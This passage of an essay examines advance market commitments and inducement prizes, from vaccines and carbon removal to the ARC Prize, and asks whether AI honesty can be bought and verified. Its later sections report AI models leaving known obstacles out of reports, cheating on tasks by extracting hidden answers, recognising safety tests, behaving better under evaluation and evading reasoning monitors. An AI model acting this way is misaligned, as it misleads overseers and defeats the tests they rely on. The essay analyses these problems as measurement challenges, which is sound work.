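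Over the whole programme, however, Gavi's forecasts were too high. The final evaluation, published by Gavi, calls them "structurally optimistic" and finds that they made manufacturers less confident. Annual purchases had still not reached 200 million doses by 2019.

India accounted for much of the missing demand. It has more children than any other eligible country, but it did not introduce the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states. To estimate how many more children could have been immunised, Kremer and colleagues looked at another vaccine that India introduced with Gavi's help in 2013, which reached 79 million children there by 2018. Similar uptake of the pneumococcal vaccine would have increased the number of children immunised under the programme by more than half.

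The co-payment of 20 cents a dose may have been a mistake. Abolishing it in every country would have been worthwhile if doing so had a 9 per cent chance of bringing India in early, even if another health programme could provide a year of healthy life for $150. Nobody knows whether it would have brought India in early. According to Secure PCV, India later expanded the programme nationwide and reached 97 per cent coverage within seven years. That expansion accounts for much of the recent rise in coverage in the countries Gavi supports.

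### More supply than invention

The evidence of success is weakest for the programme's first official objective, which was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines. Two vaccines were almost finished when the programme began, and only one new vaccine, the Serum Institute's, qualified after them. MSF says manufacturers had begun their research before the AMC existed. The final evaluation found no evidence that the programme accelerated research on new vaccines, though it found that the AMC had shown manufacturers the value of the market in poorer countries.

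Pfizer and GSK both improved their packaging by developing four-dose vials. Pfizer had started with single-dose vials and GSK with two-dose vials. According to the evaluation, the four-dose vials were very important for increasing supply and lowering the cost per dose.

Competition from another manufacturer also came later than the designers had expected, and without it the programme did little to drive down prices. Holding back part of the fund may have helped to attract the Serum Institute, but the institute also received push funding, and the two effects are hard to separate.

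A supporter can reply that the programme's target was technologically close, so more factories mattered most. That defends the programme well but gives little reason to expect the same mechanism to produce inventions. David Manheim, the third Unjournal reviewer, strongly favours AMCs for known diseases but thinks they are less useful for new diseases and more distant technologies.

### Operation Warp Speed

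In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which ordered large quantities of COVID-19 vaccine from several firms before regulators had approved any. The orders came to $29.2 billion, almost 20 times the pneumococcal fund. Regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use in December 2020.

The government's vaccine orders resembled an AMC, but it negotiated with each firm separately and did not set a common price cap. It cared more about getting vaccines quickly than about keeping prices low. It agreed to pay Pfizer only if the firm produced a working vaccine, which is pull funding. Other support reduced firms' losses if their vaccines failed, which is closer to push funding.

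It is hard to say how much the promised purchases contributed. The government also funded research directly, and the military helped with distribution. Some of the vaccines depended on decades of publicly funded research, including research on the tiny fatty particles that carry genetic material into cells. Firms could also see, without a government order, that almost every country would want a vaccine.

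The orders probably made more difference to manufacturing. Firms made doses during trials, knowing they might have to throw them away. Few would have taken that risk on the same scale without a committed buyer. Operation Warp Speed is therefore good evidence that a government can get a vaccine quickly by combining push and pull funding on a very large scale, but it doesn't show what pull funding would have achieved alone.

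### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier applies the AMC idea to technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere and store it permanently. Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, the payments company Stripe and the consultancy McKinsey founded it in 2022, when only about a dozen companies were working on such technologies and almost nobody was buying. They originally aimed to spend $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026 a group of buyers that included Stripe, Google and Anthropic added $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). The total is now $1.8 billion, for purchases up to 2040.

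Most of the money goes into offtake agreements, under which the buyers pay for each ton after the supplier has removed it. In a 2023 contract, buyers agreed to pay the company CarbonCapture $20 million for 45,500 tons by 2028, or about $440 a ton, according to Axios' *Big corporate deals bolster efforts to corral carbon* (2023). A smaller share goes to prepurchases, which pay early-stage companies in advance and are closer to push funding.

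Frontier differs from the pneumococcal AMC in how it chooses suppliers. Any firm whose vaccine met the specification could bid for a pneumococcal contract at the same maximum price. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies. It picks those it considers most promising and negotiates a price with each, so a company without a contract cannot count on being paid, however well its technology works. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains that it favours technologies with long-term potential over those that are cheap today.

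By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* listed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal, an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent. More than two-thirds of that had arrived since November 2025, so deliveries are growing quickly, but Frontier warns that some of the remaining tons may arrive late or never. If tons never arrive, buyers don't pay for them under an offtake agreement, but they lose any money they spent on a prepurchase.

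These quantities are tiny compared with the 5 to 10 billion tons a year that the world will need to remove by 2050, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2024*. Frontier aims to start an industry, and the signs of that are better. Hundreds of companies now work on carbon removal, and 67 per cent of founders in one group that received prepurchases said that Frontier's launch had contributed to their decision to start a company. But Frontier was paying these founders, and the survey did not include people who never started a company.

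Other buyers have also become far more important. Quartz (2026) puts total sales of carbon removal credits at almost $12 billion, so Frontier's contracts would make up about 6 per cent. Its early purchases may have encouraged some of the other buyers, but government policies and the carbon removal XPRIZE were also attracting companies. As with the vaccines, nobody knows how the industry would have grown without the commitment.

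The pneumococcal firms could expect Gavi to keep buying after the top-ups ended. Carbon removal has no equivalent buyer, and Frontier says the major question is whether enough demand will appear. It now plans 10 to 15 larger contracts of eight to ten years each, and will favour places where government policy is likely to cover the cost after the contracts expire.

### Measuring a ton of removed carbon

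The value of a carbon removal purchase depends entirely on measurement, because the buyer sees no difference when a supplier fails to remove a ton. A government that buys a useless vaccine, by contrast, may notice that children still fall ill.

More than 60 outside technical experts help Frontier check suppliers before it signs a contract. Frontier then relies on independent registries to certify deliveries under published rules. No registry or set of rules existed for permanent carbon removal when Frontier launched, so the buyers committed their money to a general goal. The field worked out how to measure each method while the companies were developing it. Registries have since verified deliveries for all the major methods.

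Carbon removal is much easier to measure with some methods than with others. A machine that filters carbon dioxide from the air produces a stream of gas, which the operator can meter before storing it underground. Companies that spread crushed rock on farmland rely on a chemical reaction across whole fields, so they take soil samples and estimate the total. Others add alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and they need ocean models to work out how much.

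Measurement also affects what a method costs and how far it can grow. Frontier thinks that spreading rock could remove one or two billion tons a year, but only if companies replace most soil sampling with models "without sacrificing rigor". Ocean methods could remove more than 10 billion tons a year at $70 to $200 a ton, while capturing carbon dioxide from the air would probably cost $200 to $300 a ton. Buyers may therefore have to pay more per ton if they want removal they can measure directly rather than only estimate.

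## What inducement prizes have achieved, from spaceflight to reasoning tests

An inducement prize usually pays only for the first or best demonstration, so its funder has much less to measure than a buyer of carbon removal does. The best-known modern prizes also reward feats that almost anyone can recognise, such as flying to space or driving across a desert.

| Prize | Winning condition | Purse | Teams | Outcome |
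|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari XPRIZE, 1996–2004 | Fly a privately financed, reusable craft able to carry three people to 100 km, twice within two weeks | $10 million | 26 | Won |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | Fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile desert course in under 10 hours | $1 million | 15 starters | Nobody finished |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | The same, over 132 miles | $2 million | 195 entrants, 23 starters | Won; five vehicles finished |
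| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–2018 | First privately funded team to land on the Moon, travel 500 m and send back high-definition images | $30 million, with $20 million for the first team | 5 at the end | Expired unwon |
| XPRIZE Carbon Removal, 2021–2025 | Remove more than 1,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide in a year and show a path to billions | $100 million | 1,300 | Won; four teams passed 1,000 tons |

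### To space and to the Moon

The XPRIZE Foundation launched its first prize competition in May 1996 with $2.5 million in seed money. The Ansari family funded the $10 million purse. A later rule change let teams fly one pilot and carry ballast in place of the two passengers. According to daviddarling.info's *Ansari X prize*, the same craft had to make the two required flights, and the rules limited how much of it a team could replace in between. Without that limit, a team could have won by largely rebuilding its craft between flights, which would have done little to make space travel cheaper.

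SpaceShipOne made its second qualifying flight for the XPRIZE on 4 October 2004, Scientific American reported that week. Burt Rutan designed it, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for it, and Richard Branson licensed the technology to start Virgin Galactic. According to XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All*, the prize launched a private space industry worth $2 billion. XPRIZE is assessing its own prize here, and the industry also had other sources of money and customers. Virgin Galactic, the company that grew most directly out of the prize, did not fly paying customers until 2023. The prize did show that a small private team could build a crewed spacecraft, which only governments had done before.

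The foundation's next space prize had a much harder target. The Google Lunar XPRIZE set aside $20 million for the first team to complete the mission and $10 million for milestones, according to New Atlas. The Daily Dot reports that the organisers moved the deadline from 2012 to 2014, 2016, 2017 and finally March 2018. In January 2018 XPRIZE announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time, and blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties. It had paid more than $6 million for milestones.

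Bob Richards, who ran one of the five teams, complained that it made no sense to set a deadline for private groups to do what only three superpowers had done. Quartz reported that all five teams planned to carry on. Israel's SpaceIL reached the Moon in April 2019, a year after the deadline, but its lander crashed. The prize's sponsor had kept most of its money, and the teams and their backers paid for the failure.

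### Driverless vehicles

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers on dangerous journeys. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Fifteen vehicles set off from Barstow, California, for Primm, Nevada, on 13 March 2004 (DARPA, 2014). The most successful vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles, according to DARPA's report to Congress, before it got stuck on a rock (R&D World, 2025).

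To win, a team had to finish within ten hours and be the fastest. Because the time limit was an absolute standard, DARPA did not have to pay $1 million for a seven-mile drive, as it would have if the prize had gone to whoever got furthest. The next day the agency announced a second race with double the prize money.

Five vehicles completed that race in October 2005. Four took less than seven and a half hours, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, and Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The teams had 18 months to learn from the first attempt, which probably helped them more than the extra $1 million did.

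The armed forces fell far short of the 2015 goal, and DARPA's races mainly influenced civilian cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, from a rival team at Carnegie Mellon University, went on to lead Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* credits the races with creating the research community behind later driverless vehicles. The races did bring these people together and give them a common test, but Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles with government grants since the 1980s. The prize therefore drew on two decades of push funding.

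### Carbon removal

The Musk Foundation funded the largest of these prizes, which was for carbon removal. XPRIZE chose 20 finalists and gave them a year to remove more than 1,000 net tons of carbon dioxide each. They also had to estimate their costs at a million tons and describe a plausible path to a billion (XPRIZE, 2025). Only four finalists passed the 1,000-ton mark, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Jackson School Alumnus’ Company Wins XPRIZE in Carbon Removal*.

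Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland in India, won $50 million. NetZero received $15 million, Vaulted Deep $8 million and UNDO Carbon $5 million. XPRIZE had already given $15 million to teams with promising early demonstrations and $5 million to students. These earlier awards eased the burden of working for years before being paid. No finalist in the ocean or air categories met the full standard, so XPRIZE gave $1 million to the team that came closest in each.

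At the average price in Frontier's contracts, removing 1,000 tons would cost about $370,000, so the $50 million was a reward for showing that a method works and might grow. The tonnage test could not establish this, and judges ranked the teams on their operations, costs and sustainability. The test may also have favoured methods that a young company can expand quickly, such as spreading rock, over air-filtering machines, which are expensive to build but make the carbon removed easier to measure. XPRIZE did praise Mati Carbon's approach to verification.

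Half of the 1,300 teams formed in order to compete. Scientific American reported that Mati Carbon was three years old when it won, so it was founded after the prize launched. New teams are better evidence of a prize's influence than total investment in an industry, because they could not have been doing the work already. Some might have started anyway, since buyers, including Frontier, were entering the market in the same years.

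### Do prizes multiply money?

The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE spent more than $100 million, which supporters of prizes often describe as a tenfold return. Some teams may have overrated their chances, but most of the money must have been spent for reasons other than the purse. Only one team could win, so their combined expected winnings were at most $10 million. The average team spent about $3.8 million, while an equal chance of winning was worth about $385,000.

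Many teams hoped to have a business afterwards. One company behind a lunar team raised $90 million from investors in a single round, which a $20 million prize could not have repaid. Latitude Media's *What the XPrize winners tell us about the state of carbon removal* points out that the leading carbon removal teams had revenue from sources other than carbon credits. They were therefore not relying on the prize either. Fame attracted other teams and helped teams find sponsors. The lunar teams appeared in a 32-page feature in *National Geographic* and a web series whose executive producer was the film director J.J. Abrams. The organisers' figures do not separate these motives.

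The lunar teams and their parent companies raised more than $300 million, which is more than ten times the $30 million purse. The Ansari and lunar prizes therefore had about the same ratio of outside money to purse, although only the Ansari prize produced a spacecraft that met its condition. The lunar total includes government contracts, and some of the companies may have raised the money for other projects.

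The money that teams spend competing for a prize is a cost to society, because it pays for engineers, workshops and materials that could have produced something else. The purse only moves money from the donor to the winner. If 26 teams spend $100 million to produce a spacecraft worth $60 million to the world, the world is $40 million worse off, even if the donor paid only $10 million and considers it a bargain. The donor gains from the teams' spending only to the extent that they would otherwise have used the money for something less valuable. If a safety prize drew researchers away from other useful safety work, the field would lose whatever that work would have achieved.

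Some of the spending also duplicates other teams' work. If each team spends $4 million and has an independent one in five chance of success, the first team adds 20 percentage points to the chance that somebody succeeds. The tenth adds less than 3 points, and the 26th less than a tenth of a point. Losing teams still produce benefits, such as trained people and new companies, and the failures of 2004 helped make the 2005 race a success. But a funder has to look for those benefits directly, because it cannot infer them from the amount spent.

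### Evidence from other prizes

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the prizes that somebody won. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to assemble a broader list in *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022). The list covers prizes for well-specified goals, with amounts announced in advance, from the British government's 1714 prize for finding longitude at sea to the modern XPRIZEs. It includes the Orteig Prize, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927 for flying from New York to Paris, and the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which took 18 years to win.

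Most of the completed prizes on the list had a winner, but the list does not give a reliable success rate. The researchers spent only 10 to 12 hours looking for prizes and describe the project as incomplete. Their summary table has eight entries, some covering several prizes, and shows none that expired unwon, although the Google Lunar XPRIZE had expired without a winner four years earlier. The list also cannot show what inventors would have done without the money.

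One mathematics prize suggests that winners might have done much the same work without the money. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and turned the money down.

Better statistical evidence comes from English farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied awards made by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. The society rotated many of its prizes among types of technology on a fixed schedule, so it was not simply choosing the ones that were already advancing fastest. The prizes attracted many more entries and raised the quality of patents filed at the time. The economists found that this was new inventive work rather than just effort diverted from elsewhere.

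In the farm machinery contests, medals mattered more than cash, but a medal could also help a manufacturer sell its machines, so the desire for fame is hard to separate from commercial hopes here too. The machines were also fairly close to what inventors could already build, so the results may not carry over to inventions that depend on a scientific advance.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize applies the same idea to an AI capability. It uses ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet first published in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule, such as reflecting a shape or filling a gap, turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It has two attempts to get every square right.

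A computer can therefore mark the answers without expert judgement. The organisers keep 120 puzzles secret for the final scoring so that entrants cannot memorise the answers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, so the organisers know that people can solve them all. Funders of AI safety research rarely have an answer key like this.

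The winning threshold was 85 per cent on the secret puzzles. Entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, with about $50 of computing in 2025. Entrants had to publish their code before they learned their final scores. This rule reduces the secrecy that contests encourage, and the 2025 winner built on the 2024 winning entry.

Nobody reached the threshold in either year. In 2025, 1,455 teams took part, and the organisers paid $25,000 for the best score, 24.03 per cent. On 4 December 2026 they announced that four teams had passed the threshold. Yi-Chia Chen had the top score, 91.25 per cent, according to both Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

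In 2025 ARC Prize offered $700,000 to the top teams that passed 85 per cent, and promised to carry the money forward if nobody did. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 contest still offered $700,000 in total, but only $150,000 of it depended on passing the threshold. Another $275,000 went to the highest scores, regardless of whether they passed, and $275,000 went to the best written explanation of a solution, which judges marked on six criteria.

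Under the rules, the $150,000 was also meant to go to the first solution to pass, but Faisal reports that all four teams shared it. The organisers run the secret test only after the contest closes, so it is unclear what "first" would mean. They award every prize at their "sole discretion", according to ARC Prize. These terms may be good enough for researchers who enjoy the problem and want recognition, but probably not for a company that must borrow to compete.

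It is hard to say how much of the improvement the prize caused. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely available language model, compressed to run on four graphics processors. The entrant did a lot of work to make the model fit and to organise its attempts, but the prize had not paid for the model. However, a far smaller model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, so some of the progress did not depend on large general-purpose models.

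The organisers' stated goal was to speed up the discovery of artificial general intelligence, but the threshold measured something narrower. Before the 2026 contest, Chollet and colleagues had concluded that reaching 85 per cent was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new ideas. The organisers are now developing a fourth version of the test, which will require systems to invent ideas as well as apply them.

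A third version, launched in March 2026, puts an AI agent into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100 per cent. The best agent in the contest scored 72.56 per cent, so no one has won the money yet.

Outside the contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3 per cent under the organisers' standard setup. Months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model when it could retain its reasoning and condense its record of earlier moves. Because the same model can pass or fail depending on the software around it, a prize's specification has to fix the test conditions as well as the score. The contest does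 this by running every entry offline on set hardware, which rules out models available only over the internet, including Astra.

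## What a funder must be able to specify and verify before paying

Most results that a funder might want to buy have no answer key, unlike the ARC Prize's puzzles. To promise money for such a result, the funder needs a stated target, a test, an adjudicator both sides trust, resistance to gaming, and validity, meaning that a supplier who passes the test has achieved what the funder wanted. The table applies these five requirements to the village that wanted a bakery.

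| Requirement | In the village |
|---|---|
| Stated target | Fresh, wholesome bread in 800-gram loaves |
| Test | A weekly check of ten loaves for weight, ingredients and age |
| Adjudicator | A food inspector from another town, who works for neither side |
| Resistance to gaming | The inspector chooses the loaves, so the baker cannot set aside ten good ones |
| Validity | Bread that passes is bread that people want to eat |

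Gaming and validity are separate problems. Entrants game a test when they hide their bad results. If an entrant can follow every rule honestly and still pass with work that isn't useful, the test is not valid.

### How a vaccine meets all five

Vaccine funders use a target product profile to list the minimum features they will accept. The profile for the pneumococcal AMC required a vaccine to cover strains responsible for at least 60 per cent of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including types 1, 5 and 14. It also allowed no more than three doses in a baby's first year.

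Clinical trials test a vaccine by assigning volunteers at random to receive it or a comparison, usually without telling anyone who received which. A firm with a new pneumococcal vaccine can measure antibodies in infants' blood and show that those who received it respond about as well as those who received an approved vaccine, without waiting for children to fall ill. This shortcut is valid because earlier trials counted cases of disease and established roughly how much antibody goes with protection.

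The World Health Organization then decides whether the vaccine is fit for United Nations agencies to buy, a process called prequalification. Its experts review the trial data, inspect the factory and test samples. WHO neither makes vaccines nor pays the subsidy, so both sides can trust its decision. Firms have few ways to game the trials. They register their plans in advance, which makes it hard to change the measure of success afterwards, and being in a trial does not change how an infant's immune system responds to the vaccine. The countries' co-payment makes the funder less likely to subsidize a vaccine that passes every test but that nobody wants.

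Firms can influence the target by lobbying, so Kremer and colleagues suggest that several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the funder's money. They also warn that once a funder has set money aside for one disease, the people who write the terms will care more about getting a product to market than about saving money.

### A promise not to deceive

Suppose a funder offers a prize for an AI system that "will not deceive its operators", meaning the people or companies that run it. This specification leaves open whether an omission counts as deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an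 agent can run only nine of ten checks and reports that nine passed, some judges would call the report deceptive and others would call it a poor summary, so a prize worth millions could depend on which judges the funder chose.

The funder also has to decide whether deception requires intent. If it does, the adjudicator must find out what information the system had when it answered. Nobody has a reliable way to do that. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ideas on it. If intent is unnecessary, every unintentional error counts as a failure, and the funder ends up paying for accuracy.

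An independent adjudicator would need access that only the developer can give. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the model and its unedited reasoning, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A prize could require entrants to give the adjudicator full access and let it decide what to publish, but companies with valuable secrets might then choose not to enter.

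METR tried to measure how well the model handled software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. An adjudicator could therefore defend several scores for the same model. That is tolerable in a research report, but if a large payment depended on the score, the entrant would have a strong reason to challenge it.

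### Showing that something will not happen

A vaccine trial measures the vaccine's benefit in the people who receive it, but no number of honest answers can prove that an AI system will never deceive. Tests that find no deception can only show that it is probably rare.

Suppose the funder will accept a failure rate of at most one in a million. A system that answers 100 million requests a day could still deceive someone 100 times a day at that rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, the funder needs enough trials to make that chance no more than 5 per cent:

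(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a funder needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in all if one failure occurs. Three million trials cost $300,000 at 10 cents each, but if each trial is a long task, they might cost $10 each, or $30 million. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 25 working years to check them all. The funder would have to use software to check most of the answers, and any deception the software missed would count as a success.

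Good entrants also face a large risk of failing by chance. A system that fails once in two million uses is twice as safe as the funder requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. Even a system ten times as safe as required would fail about a quarter of the time. The funder could run more trials and allow a few failures, which would be fairer to entrants but cost more.

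Existing tests are far smaller. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one by the safety firm Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. This is enough to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated 62.8 per cent. But no failures in 1,000 runs would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3 per cent. Running one scenario five times also gives less information than running five different scenarios once each.

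The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose that only one conversation in 1,000 gives the system a reason to deceive. Three million conversations then include about 3,000 such cases. If the system is honest in all of them, it probably deceives people in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. If the operator later gives the system a different job, in which one conversation in ten gives it a reason to deceive, the same evidence is consistent with an overall failure rate of one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit.

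The promised safety property should also hold in more capable successors. A vaccine manufacturer needs approval to change its product substantially, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Even a modest upgrade can weaken a safety property, as when GPT-6.2 Astra reported obstacles less reliably than the model it replaced. A more capable system may also find opportunities for deception that its predecessor could not use. A funder who wants a lasting result therefore has to pay for a training method that produces honest systems and test that method on several systems, although no test can cover systems that do not yet exist.

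### Systems that recognise the test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Its engineers did this deliberately, but an AI system can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it should assume later Astra models always know when they are being tested.

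Other companies' models can also detect safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. The finding came from Neo Research, which studied models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

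Recognising a test undermines it only if the system then behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

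Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on the author's wider set of such traps, against about 30 per cent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. The author suspects that Fable 5.2 takes advantage of weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 and has mainly improved at avoiding recognisable traps. A prize for the best score on those traps could therefore have rewarded the ability to spot them.

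Test recognition does not always make a system look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Naming the wrong purpose had the opposite effect from naming the right one. This may explain peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

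A funder relying on such a test could refuse to pay for a good system or pay for a bad one. Comparing test results with real use would help show whether the test is valid, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. But an outside adjudicator can make this comparison only if the developer shares its records of real use, and a system entered for a prize before its release has no such records.

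### Why most of the money can go to failures

Even a fairly accurate test can lead a funder to pay mostly for entries that do not work. Suppose a safety prize attracts 200 entries, of which two work. The test passes both, but it also wrongly passes 5 per cent of the other 198, or about ten. About 12 entries pass, so about five in six payments go to entries that do not work.

The share of payments made in error depends on how many entries were good to begin with. Suppose ten vaccines reach late trials and half of them work. A test that passes every good vaccine and 5 per cent of bad ones will pass, on average, five good vaccines and 0.25 bad ones, so about one payment in 20 is a mistake. A technologically close target is easier to buy partly because most of the bad ideas have already dropped out.

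A larger prize can make the problem worse. If better publicity doubles the number of entries to 400 without adding any that work, about 10 in 11 payments go to entries that don't work. AI systems that can cheaply write plausible research papers have a similar effect.

To limit mistaken payments to one in ten, the funder would need a test that wrongly passed only about one bad entry in 900. It could also add a second test, which would cut mistaken payments to about one in five if it also had a 5 per cent error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's. The tests are not independent if the same flaw lets an entry pass both, as would happen if both used artificial scenarios that the system recognised as artificial.

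The funder may still get good value. If it pays $1 million for each pass, it spends about $12 million for two methods that work, or $6 million each, and one of them might be worth far more than that. But somebody has to find out later which two work. Otherwise, AI companies may rely on the other ten, in which case the prize will have made their systems less safe.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

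These calculations treat the error rate as fixed, but it usually rises once money depends on the test. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." For example, a system that often admits its mistakes may be honest, but if a funder pays for admissions of error, a developer can train a system to apologise after every answer.

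Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that a payment can do harm even when the measure it depends on is accurate. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. The scores may measure basic skills well, but the pay gives the teacher a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

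In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and extra effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. On a fixed salary, the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks. A bonus for the measured task makes an hour on it worth more to the worker than an hour on anything else. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer can do best by paying a fixed salary with no bonus, even if it can measure the other task perfectly.

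Before a funder offers a prize for one part of a problem, it has to know whether that part is useful without the others. Suppose 10 salaried researchers work on honesty in AI systems. Five try to improve test scores, and five study whether the improvements will carry over to stronger systems. A funder then offers a large prize for the test scores, which attracts 10 more people, and all 20 work on raising the scores. If the work is useful only when both parts succeed, its value might be the number of people on one part multiplied by the number on the other, which would fall from 25 to zero. If each part is useful separately, its value might be the sum, which would rise from 10 to 20.

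### The dispute over perplexity

Leading AI companies argued over a similar problem in late 2026. They wanted to limit how fast AI capabilities grew, so they needed a shared way to measure them. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors score lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

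On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for agreed limits with safeguards before each further step.

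Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it was easy to game as a limit and missed much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave well, and perplexity measures none of this.

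Under a limit on pre-training perplexity, a developer gains by making its model look worse than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a very capable model would have infinite perplexity if it gave every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but other cases are less clear. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into units or to train its model to predict several words at once, and either could affect the score. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps to train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

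The measure can also miss real progress when nobody is gaming it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

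Kaplan also argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning leads to the same prediction. Companies would put more effort into the measured part of their work if progress on it were rewarded, and would shift effort elsewhere if that progress were capped.

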